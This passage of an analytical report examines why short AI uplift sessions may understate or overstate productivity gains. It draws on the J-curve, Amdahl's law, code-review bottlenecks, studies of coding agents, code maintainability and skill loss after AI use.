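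With this method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the true level of US TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. On this estimate, hidden investment in software was still holding down measured productivity 30 years after Solow's remark. The effect of AI was small then, but growing. These estimates all infer hidden investment from share prices. If software-heavy firms were worth more because they faced little competition or because investors were too optimistic, the method would count that extra value as hidden investment too.

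### Early evidence on AI

The most detailed evidence of a dip in productivity with AI comes from American factories. McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys for 2017 and 2021, before generative AI, when industrial AI meant tools such as machine vision for spotting defects. Plants that used more AI looked more productive in a simple comparison. But after the researchers accounted for size, industry, management, equipment and other technology, a plant with one standard deviation more AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

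They also tried to isolate the effect of AI by using some plants' reports that a lack of AI expertise was a barrier. This produced a loss of about 44%, but only for plants whose use of AI depended on having that expertise. The researchers do not present it as a definitive causal estimate, and plants short of AI expertise may differ from others in ways the survey did not capture. The smaller figure is a safer guide to a typical plant, although it could also reflect unmeasured differences between plants.

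The losses seem to be more than an accounting error like the one in the invented company, whose accounts overlooked a useful asset. AI-using plants accumulated unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all signs of disrupted production. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss in TFP was associated with abandoning management practices that had previously worked well, such as closely tracking production targets.

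Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. But these results include only businesses that survived. If some closed because AI adoption went badly, the average for survivors overstates the gains a firm could have expected when it adopted. The surveys also do not record the year each plant began using AI, so they cannot show how long the dip lasted.

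Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, cover a wider range of AI, including generative AI and agents. They measure a firm's AI investment by the AI-skilled people it employs. This investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. Using job descriptions, they trace the gains to AI-skilled jobs that build organisation capital, which is lasting, firm-specific knowledge that staff acquire by doing the work.

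The J-curve predicts that pattern, but AI also improved enormously over the same years. Firms might have gained recently because their earlier investment finally produced results or because the newer tools were better. The link to organisation capital favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. To separate them, researchers could compare firms with and without earlier AI experience that start using the same new model at the same time.

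National statistics are even harder to interpret. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Brynjolfsson estimated US productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade. Brynjolfsson argued that a "harvest phase" had begun, but said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm this. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation, and left open whether a J-curve was the reason.

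The J-curve is difficult to test with national productivity figures because it can explain almost any of them. Weak productivity fits the early dip, but it also fits a technology that does not help much. Strong productivity fits the later rise. Evidence that firms are building something useful, such as the job descriptions in the study by Babina and colleagues, is more informative.

### What this means for a session's result

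An uplift session leaves out both the cost of reorganising and the benefit. Suppose researchers had tested the finished ordering system on a few clerks for an afternoon and calculated from their speed that it would raise the company's sales by 3%. That estimate would be too high for years 1 and 2, when sales were 10% lower, and too low for years 3 to 6, when they were 6% higher. Over all six years the company sold $60.4 million of goods, compared with $60 million if it had never built the system, a gain of 0.7%. Total sales did not catch up until the sixth year, so even a careful five-year study would have found a loss.

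The corrected productivity figures count the half-built system as output. That is right for judging whether the company is wasting its money, but the company still has $1 million less to sell, so the correction does not help an employer who needs finished work this year. A forecast of output over the next 12 months should include the full dip, while a forecast of output in ten years' time depends more on whether the investment will pay off.

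A session can also miss the later gain entirely if that gain comes from changing the task. For example, a session could measure how much faster a company's analysts write a weekly sales report for managers when they use AI. If the company later lets managers ask an AI system about the sales data themselves, it may stop producing the report. Measuring report-writing speed would not show how much time this saves, or what the company loses if managers misread the answers.

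### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Economists study electricity and computers because these technologies succeeded. A technology that caused a dip in productivity and then disappointed its buyers would rarely be studied, so a dip looks like a more reliable sign of later gains than it is. Even the list of successes is uncertain. Economists use the term "general purpose technologies" for those with wide uses and many follow-on inventions, and some have applied it to lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering. David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand." Calling AI a general purpose technology does not establish that a firm now losing money on it will later recover the cost.

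AI doesn't require new buildings, and it has also spread much faster than electric motors, which supplied under 5% of factory power 16 years after their first use. Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* summarises a study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI. Where employers provided both a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work. But two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out changes larger than 2%. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, rising to 17% where employers encouraged use.

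Earnings and hours don't measure output, so these workers may have produced more without being paid more. But the study shows that people can adopt a tool within two years while most of their jobs keep the same tasks. So how quickly a tool spreads is a poor guide to how long reorganisation will take.

AI could shorten the reorganisation, which electric motors could not do. Much of the hidden investment in the computer age consisted of writing software, documenting procedures and training staff, and current AI systems can do a good deal of this. If AI let the invented company build its ordering system in one year instead of two, the company would lose $1 million in sales rather than $2 million and would catch up in its third year rather than its sixth. Brynjolfsson describes "a small cohort of power users" who already automate whole processes with AI agents and finish in hours what used to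 take weeks. He also says that many businesses still make minimal use of AI, so these users are not typical. But AI may not speed up agreement on who approves a decision or whose job should change.

Firms with little to replace may also adapt faster. The factory owners who delayed electrification had buildings designed for shafts, and in the study by McElheran and colleagues, young firms fared better with AI than old ones. A forecast based on established manufacturers could therefore be too slow for a start-up organised around AI from the start.

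The historical lag is least useful for judging what one determined person could do. It is an average over thousands of firms, many of which had good reasons to wait. Some manufacturers were already reporting 20 or 30% more output in 1901, about two decades before the national surge. Someone who plans to misuse AI has no staff to retrain and no customers to keep supplied during the change. Their progress depends on their skill with the tools and on how long the physical work takes, and we can't learn either from the history of factories. An assessor who assumed they would need as long as the average firm could badly underestimate the near-term risk. The comparison with firms is more reasonable for a large state weapons programme, which also has departments, established procedures and expensive equipment.

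## The case for overstatement: the rest of the work does not speed up

A short trial may miss gains that come later from practice and reorganisation, but it can also make AI look more useful than it is, because it usually covers only one step of a job. In software, that step is writing code, which AI does well. Timing stops when the code passes its tests, before anyone has reviewed it, merged it with colleagues' work or released it to customers. If AI does little for those later steps, a team that writes code three times as fast will finish far less than three times as much software.

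*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, argues that a pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review) counts as finished output only after it passes review, testing, security checks and deployment. According to a figure it cites from Google, developers spend about 60 minutes of active work on a change after sending it for review. Adding an hour to both groups' average times in the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues gives 221 minutes without Copilot and 131 with it, which lowers the uplift ratio from 2.26 to 1.69. This is only an illustration, because Google's changes differ from the small web server in the trial. It also leaves out the reviewer's time, which would lower the ratio further.

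### Amdahl's law

A simple formula gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. Suppose the job takes T hours without AI, and AI makes a share p of it s times as fast. That part now takes pT/s hours, and the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives:

uplift on the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning in 1967 to computers with several processors.

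In a hypothetical 100-hour software project, coding takes 30 hours, review takes 15, and everything else, such as design, meetings and release, takes 55. If AI makes coding three times as fast, the project takes 80 hours, an uplift of 1.25. A trial that timed only the coding would measure an uplift of 3. If the AI-written code also takes reviewers 50% longer to check, the project's uplift falls to about 1.14.

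| Invented project, hours | Coding | Review | Everything else | Total | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 15 | 55 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Coding three times as fast | 10 | 15 | 55 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Coding three times as fast, review half as long again | 10 | 22.5 | 55 | 87.5 | 1.14 |
| Coding takes no time | 0 | 15 | 55 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Coding and review both three times as fast | 10 | 5 | 55 | 70 | 1.43 |

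The uplift cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 1.43 here, however good the coding tool becomes. If review grew from 15 hours to 35, the increase would cancel the whole gain.

Pass-through is the share of a gain on one task that shows up in finished output. In the second row of the table, a 200% gain in coding speed produces a 25% gain in output, so pass-through is 12.5%. In the third row it is about 7%. But someone who spends 90% of their time coding would produce 2.5 times as much output with the same tool, so a coding session overstates their gain much less.

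Amdahl's law assumes that people can use the hours they save on one step to work on the others. In a team with separate reviewers, programmers may not be able to do this. Suppose programmers submit 20 changes a week and the reviewers can handle up to 24. If AI triples the number of changes to 60, only 24 get through, and the queue grows by 36 every week. Review is now a bottleneck, a step that limits total output, so an even faster coding tool would not increase that output.

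A longer wait for review does not always reduce output. If every change waits two extra days but reviewers keep up, the team loses two days of output once and then finishes as many changes per week as it submits. Output falls more if reviewers cannot keep up, or if each change takes more of their working time.

### Code and finished work in 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested whether extra code becomes extra software. Their data cover 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and come from Jellyfish, a company whose product tracks engineering teams' activity. The roughly 300 million recorded events include code submissions, calendar entries and updates in Jira, a task-management program.

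The study has a staggered-adoption design. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopted depended largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which should have little to do with how fast the firm was growing.

After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished output by counting resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in use, and completed "epics" (whole features or projects). Neither count rose by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Even a 12% increase would be about 40% of the rise in lines of code. Agents may still have increased output, and many firms would be glad of a 10% increase.

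Review seems to explain much of the gap. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments. According to a French news report on the study, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, review time rose 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled.

Firms could also have used the gain to employ fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A firm that kept its output steady with 10% fewer engineers would have raised output per engineer by 11%, and the study might not have detected the cut.

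Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the new results from 655 firms. Agents raised lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, although Chen and Stratton call the last figure borderline. The 13.7% is slightly above the limit in the August version, but the set of firms has changed and the new data include five more months, when better tools were available. The estimated gain in output is higher than before, but pass-through from lines of code to resolved issues is only about 31%, so most of the coding gain is still lost.

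Pull requests took 56.1% longer to go from submission to approval. They waited longer for a reviewer, and the review took longer too. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which may mean reviewers were catching most of the extra mistakes.

### From lines of code to releases

A second large study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows individual developers through more stages of the work. It combines public activity by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. The researchers matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

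They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises throughout a task, and agents that work alone until a task is done. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three generations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
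| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates, which for commits are 36% from autocomplete, 109% from supervised agents and 34% from agents that work alone. The researchers did not follow one group of developers through all three generations, so they did not observe anyone making 180% more commits and 30% more releases.

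Some of the drop between commits and releases may come from a difference in the sample. The release figures include only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, and they were probably more active than average. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by only 62% among the most active. But Demirer and colleagues find a similar decline from stage to stage among developers with different levels of earlier activity, so the difference in the sample is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

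Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review. If output at one stage grows by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by:

(θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on what it receives from the stage before. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well extra material from that stage can make up for a shortage of human effort. When σ is 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s.

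The values that best fit the autocomplete results are about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Applying the formula at each stage turns autocomplete's 228% rise in lines of code into a 9% rise in releases, close to the measured 10%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because human work at later stages would already be limiting output.

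Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that ceiling. Under the model, the agents must have helped with later stages as well as coding. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves towards the end of the process as tools improve, and that the gap between coding gains and finished software may narrow. They describe the model as highly stylised, and it holds human effort at each later stage fixed, whereas real developers can move their time to where they need it.

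A release is still worth little if nobody uses it. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps came out each month before the spring of 2025, and about 100,000 came out in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were not very good or users had no more time to find and try them.

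### Why the two studies give different sizes

Supervised agents raised pull requests by 65% in Demirer and colleagues' GitHub study, while agents of all kinds raised them by 23% in the August version of Chen and Stratton's study of firms. One reason for the gap is that Demirer and colleagues count only people who had started using the tools, whereas Chen and Stratton date adoption by firm, and many employees may not use a tool their employer has bought. If 40% of a firm's engineers use an agent and each submits 60% more pull requests, the firm's total rises by only 24%.

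The GitHub figures also average each person's percentage change, which gives occasional programmers a lot of weight. Suppose one developer goes from two commits a week to four and another from 50 to 55. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 13% more commits, which is the figure an employer cares about. The GitHub sample mixes full-time professionals with people who contribute now and then, and it covers only public projects, so it includes little of the private company software in the Jellyfish data.

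People may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by studying developers who started using Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Their commits were still about 23% higher 21 to 30 weeks later. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on this bias. It is well below the 109% for supervised agents, but not small compared with the gains that firms saw.

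The two studies also measure finished output differently. A release is a numbered version of a program and may contain one small fix or a year of work, so a developer can publish more releases without finishing more features. A resolved issue is a single task, which can also be large or small. For these reasons, the 30% rise in releases does not contradict the much smaller rise in resolved issues. The study of firms is a better guide for an employer planning next year's output, while the GitHub study is more useful for understanding what motivated individuals do with the tools.

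### Automating review

AI could ease a bottleneck in code review by reviewing code too. The best evidence that this keeps work moving comes from the software company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

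Merge rates and revert rates (how often developers undo a change) stayed roughly stable, so the company avoided the growing queue in the invented team. Humans still reviewed 68% of pull requests, and because the total had grown so much, that was more than twice as many as before. But the reviews became less detailed. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and much of the added reviewing consisted of approvals without any comment.

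He and colleagues point out that a stable merge rate is weak evidence about quality once the standard for merging has changed. They also had no measure of the value of the added code. Because automated review reached the whole company at about the same time, they could not compare otherwise similar teams with and without it. So the company's experience shows that a firm can merge twice as much code per engineer when AI does much of the reviewing, but not that its customers got twice as much useful software.

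A smaller test shows how pull request counts can overstate gains in output. Jellyfish turned on an AI reviewer for 18 of its own engineers, who then submitted more than twice as many pull requests without writing more code. They had changed how they divided up and shipped their work.

In most firms, AI has not taken over review. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms in the revised study by Chen and Stratton had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. In *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), an interview study, four companies gave agents limited tasks such as code review or fault analysis, but the agents' output still had to pass human review, tests or other safeguards before the next step. Automation may come more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. For example, one company under safety regulation required two evaluators for each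 code review.

The long-run forecast depends heavily on whether the rest of the work speeds up too. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulate software output up to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These figures come from a model, but they show that a forecaster needs an estimate for review at least as much as a better estimate for coding. Even if review speeds up, other steps can become the limit. In the invented 100-hour project, making both review and coding three times as fast raises the uplift from 1.25 to only 1.43, because the other 55 hours remain.

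### Moving people to the slow step

Firms can also give the slow step more staff. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, treats production as a sequence of steps that firms bundle into jobs. Dividing the steps among specialists makes each one quicker, but every handover between people has a cost. When AI carries out several consecutive steps, the best way to divide the rest may change. For example, a firm might have one person specify a feature and check the AI's finished version, instead of employing separate people to specify, code and test it.

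The revised study by Chen and Stratton offers some evidence that firms are already moving people from coding to review. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The fall would equal the rise if firms had originally spent about twice as much labour on coding as on review, as in the invented project. Output still rose much less than the amount of code did, so this shift had not removed the bottleneck by August 2026.

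One obstacle is that reviewers need to know the code. People already familiar with it carried out 82.8% of the reviews, which makes it hard to clear a queue by hiring newcomers or borrowing staff from another team. That limit should ease as people learn unfamiliar parts of the system, though by how much is unknown, so a study of the first few months could understate the eventual gain.

### Value that issue counts miss

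Another objection is that counting resolved issues understates what firms gained. In a commentary on a preliminary version of the Harvard study, Jellyfish suggests that engineers may have spent the saved time on more testing, more thorough reviews, harder tasks or fixing old code. All of this could benefit a firm without increasing the number of features it ships. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring engineering work, so it has an interest in how firms interpret such results, but its argument is reasonable.

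If engineers were taking on bigger issues, a flat count of issues would hide a real increase in output. To check for this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. They found no evidence that the average predicted length had changed, so bigger issues are an unlikely explanation for the flat count. The check is less informative about improvements that don't change an issue's size, such as better tests, and it doesn't measure how much customers valued the result.

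The same uncertainty can also support the case for overstatement, because counts of finished software can exaggerate value as well as miss it. The app stores had many more new products but no more total use. For an employer, revenue, customer retention or hours saved by users would be better measures than issues or releases, although they take longer to change and depend on much besides AI.

### People who work alone

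A person working alone can act on the results at once, without waiting for a colleague. Much of the work with coding agents on GitHub already happens this way. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 pull requests that agents produced between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer read the agent's code, made any fixes and merged it.

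Those figures show that handovers are often absent, but not that the lone developers finished more. A lone developer still has to read the code, and those hours count in Amdahl's law just as a colleague's would. But lone developers avoid the queue and can move saved time to another step without asking anyone. Their uplift should therefore be closer to the 1.25 in the invented project than to that of a team whose reviewers are already at their limit.

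The argument needs more care when assessors of misuse apply it to one determined person. Amdahl's law gives the speedup for someone who could finish the job either way, but an assessor may need to know whether the person could finish at all. If a step takes up 5% of a project's time, speeding it up can make the whole project at most about 1.05 times as fast. But if this person would never get past that step without AI, AI could turn certain failure into success. Conversely, a session may show that AI makes someone much better at planning, but the plan will still fail if they cannot do the practical work it calls for.

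## Costs and losses that appear after the session

Developers who work alone don't have to wait for review, but they still have to work with their code afterwards. A session measures time only until the work is delivered, so its result leaves out any problems that appear later. The code may be harder to maintain, and the developer may have learned less, or lost some skill, because AI did part of the thinking.

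The time AI saves can depend on how long the code stays in use. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI saves a programmer ten hours in building a feature, but the code then takes an extra half hour each month to keep working. A trial covering only the building session would measure a ten-hour saving. If the company drops the feature after two months, the net saving is nine hours. If it keeps the feature, the net saving falls to four hours after a year and zero after 20 months. After three years, the feature has taken eight more hours than it would have without AI.

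### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on maintenance. This staggered-adoption study covered 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025, and 1,380 similar projects that did not. Cursor users can store instructions for the AI among a project's files, and the researchers treated the first appearance of such a file as the adoption date.

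On average, adopters added 28.6% more lines of code per month than they otherwise would have, but the gain came almost entirely at the start. They added three to five times as many lines in the first month, and after the second month the gain was no longer statistically significant. Static-analysis warnings, which a program issues for likely bugs or poor style, rose by 30.3% and a code complexity score rose by 41.6%, and both stayed high.

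Complexity can slow later work because a developer has to understand code before changing it. If a function contains conditions nested inside loops, the developer must work out what happens on every path through it, and a fix on one path can break another. He and colleagues tested this by relating each project's complexity to the lines it added in the following month, with the size of the codebase and other factors held constant. Their estimate implies that:

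lines added next month are proportional to complexity^(−0.718)

Doubling code complexity cuts the next month's new lines of code by 39%, to 2^(−0.718), or 61%, of what they would have been. (The paper gives the fall as 64.5%, but that is the rise that halving complexity would bring.) The 41.6% increase in complexity among Cursor users would cut new lines by about 22%.

That loss is substantial, but too small to explain why the gain disappeared. Complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel the direct effect of adopting Cursor. He et al. think many developers probably became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Projects did keep adding more code in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions, but those may simply have been busy months. If the gain faded mainly because people stopped using Cursor, the study is a poor guide to how much it helps someone who keeps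 using it.

The evidence on quality is also weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Larger programs produce more warnings whoever writes them. After accounting for codebase size, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings and only about a 9% increase in complexity. The results also depend on the statistical method. One alternative method gave similar results, but another found small, non-significant falls in both warnings and complexity. Its 95% confidence interval for complexity runs from about −23% to +20%, which excludes the main estimate of a 41.6% increase, so the disagreement can't be fully explained by a shortage of data.

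These projects used tools from 2024 and 2025, and half of them had three or fewer contributors. Volunteers can drop a tool more easily than employees can, and companies often require reviews and tests that would catch some of the problems.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, repeated the analysis for agents that write whole pull requests. Complexity again rose, by about 39%, but the effect on speed depended on a project's earlier use of AI. Commits rose by 36% where agents were the first visible AI tool, but by only 3% where developers already used an AI editor. In the first group, the number of lines added was still well above normal six months later. So gains in speed don't always fade after two months, but complexity grew in both studies. However, complexity in the projects with an AI editor was already unusually high two months before the agents arrived,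 so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

The increase in complexity may also depend on how a team sets up its tools. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the same projects according to whether developers had saved shared instructions for the AI, such as coding standards. Among projects where agents were the first AI tools used, complexity rose by 53% without such instructions and by 27% with them. Careful teams are more likely to write instructions, so the instructions may explain little of the difference.

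### Changing code that AI helped to write

A complexity score indicates only indirectly how much work code will need later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured that work directly, in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the finished programs to new developers, who extended them without AI. The new developers took about as long, and produced code of similar quality, whether or not the earlier developer had used AI.

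This is good evidence against large hidden losses in a single handover. It doesn't rule out losses that build up over many changes. The experiment also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

AI agents seem to have more trouble with code that agents wrote than with code that humans wrote. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, gave agents a follow-on task in programs where either a human or an agent had written one part. Both versions of that part passed the same tests. In most comparisons, the agents' success rate was lower when they built on agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was about 4 points for fixing bugs and 8 points for restructuring code.

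Standard complexity scores generally did not explain these failures. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. The increase in complexity among Cursor projects may therefore overstate or understate their future costs.

An experiment on untidy code supports this. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) had Claude Code carry out 33 tasks on tidy and untidy versions of the same programs. It succeeded equally often on both, but used 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) on the tidy versions. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding untidy code, so their finding that the benefit is small is more persuasive than it would be from a neutral source.

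People still do most of the maintenance on code written by agents. If agents took over that work, untidy code might add only a little to the computing bill. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports that files written by agents received less maintenance than files written by people, and that humans did about 83% of the maintenance on the agents' files. Less maintenance could mean that the agents' code had fewer faults, that it mattered less, or that developers avoided code they did not understand.

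Developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described accepting code because it worked, before they could explain it or safely change it. The paper calls this "comprehension debt." When a bug appeared, some asked the AI to fix it and relied on tests to check the repair. Researchers running an hours-long trial would count such code as finished, even if the developer could not fix it a month later.

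### Performance after the AI is taken away

Experiments on learning measure this loss of understanding more directly, by testing people after the AI is removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked on fraction or reading problems for about ten minutes, some with a chatbot that already had the solutions to the fraction problems. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping to measure persistence.

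| Final three problems, without AI | Solved: earlier AI access | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: earlier AI access | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. It excluded people who solved too few early problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but kept those in the AI group who had copied the chatbot's answers. The improved version excluded people based on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

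Participants also had little reason to try hard, because their pay did not depend on correct answers. Some may have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing the chatbot. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone days later, so their results do not show whether the effect lasts.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial that was closer to real work. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes and asked them to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it, and the half who had worked with AI scored 17% lower. The largest gap was in debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and solved them on their own, which probably taught them how the library worked.

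*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found that access to AI improved learning. The 211 undergraduates in the experiment spent up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay about it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead of the control group's 50%. They also wrote better essays on the topic without AI.

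### Why the experiments disagree

People used the AI in different ways. In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Most of the undergraduates who used AI worked with it, typically asking for explanations, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. Those 9% wrote better essays than the control group while AI was available, but not a week later.

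Shen and Tamkin found the same pattern among programmers. Four who left all the coding to AI finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the AI write code and then explain it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. The groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the keenest learners may have chosen to ask for explanations.

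A trial in high-school mathematics compared different versions of an AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) recounts that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds that a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. This is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, because the students did not choose which version they got.

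The tests differed too. The undergraduates had to recall facts and explain ideas, and a chatbot can teach both through explanation. The fractions experiment tested a procedure, and the programming quiz included finding faults. People learn these skills largely by practising, so an AI that does the work for them removes the practice they need.

The participants' goals may have mattered as much. In the student experiment, the researchers told the undergraduates to learn the topic and paid them partly for performance. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible and paid everyone the same. Most jobs reward finished work, so the programming trial is probably a better guide to a busy office, while the student experiment is probably a better guide to a course or training period.

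A session that records only assisted results cannot show whether people used AI in a way that helps or harms their later work without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who did better with AI tended to do worse afterwards without it. However, those who often explained their reasoning to the AI later did better than people who never had AI.

The people in these experiments were all still learning or practising for a short time. The experiments show that AI can stop someone from gaining a skill, but not that an experienced worker loses one. The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In several medical centres, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. *Maintaining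 Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that this kind of comparison cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, the mix of patients or wider trends.

### When lost skill changes uplift

If the AI is always available and reliable, a worker's unaided skill may not matter. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet is no less productive for having forgotten long division. Skill matters when the tool is unavailable, when it cannot do part of the job, or when a person has to catch its mistakes.

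Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging, one of the skills people need to check AI-written code. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 10 tasks out of 100. A worker who catches nine of these mistakes lets one through, while a worker who catches six lets four through. The less skilled worker might finish sooner by checking less, in which case a trial that measured only time would show a higher uplift.

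*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* shows mathematically that better AI can lower productivity over longer periods. In its model, people put in less effort when AI helps more, and their skill depends on past effort. Better AI raises output at any given level of skill, but it also lowers people's skill over time. The loss can outweigh the gain if skill responds strongly enough to the change in effort. This result is theoretical, and nobody has measured how often real jobs meet that condition.

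Lost skill can also inflate measured uplift, as it did for the worker in the earlier example, who still got faster with AI over the year. In a worse case, the worker becomes slower without AI and also slower with it, because mistakes in its output take longer to find. The table compares such a developer with an equally able colleague who first tries AI after a year without it.

| Invented figures, minutes per task | Developer at the start | Developer after a year with AI | Colleague after a year without AI |
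|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 90 | 54 |
| With AI | 40 | 50 | 36 |
| Same person's uplift ratio | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

Testing the developer with and without AI would show uplift rising from 1.50 to 1.80 over the year. Comparing the developer with the colleague who never had AI gives only 54 ÷ 50, or 1.08.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate these changes. They had decision tools in mind, mainly medical ones, but the definitions also work for minutes saved per task:

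- The immediate effect is what someone gains from AI on first use. For the colleague it is 54 − 36, or 18 minutes.
- The habituation effect is the change that comes from having used AI all along instead of starting now. Here it is 36 − 50, a loss of 14 minutes.
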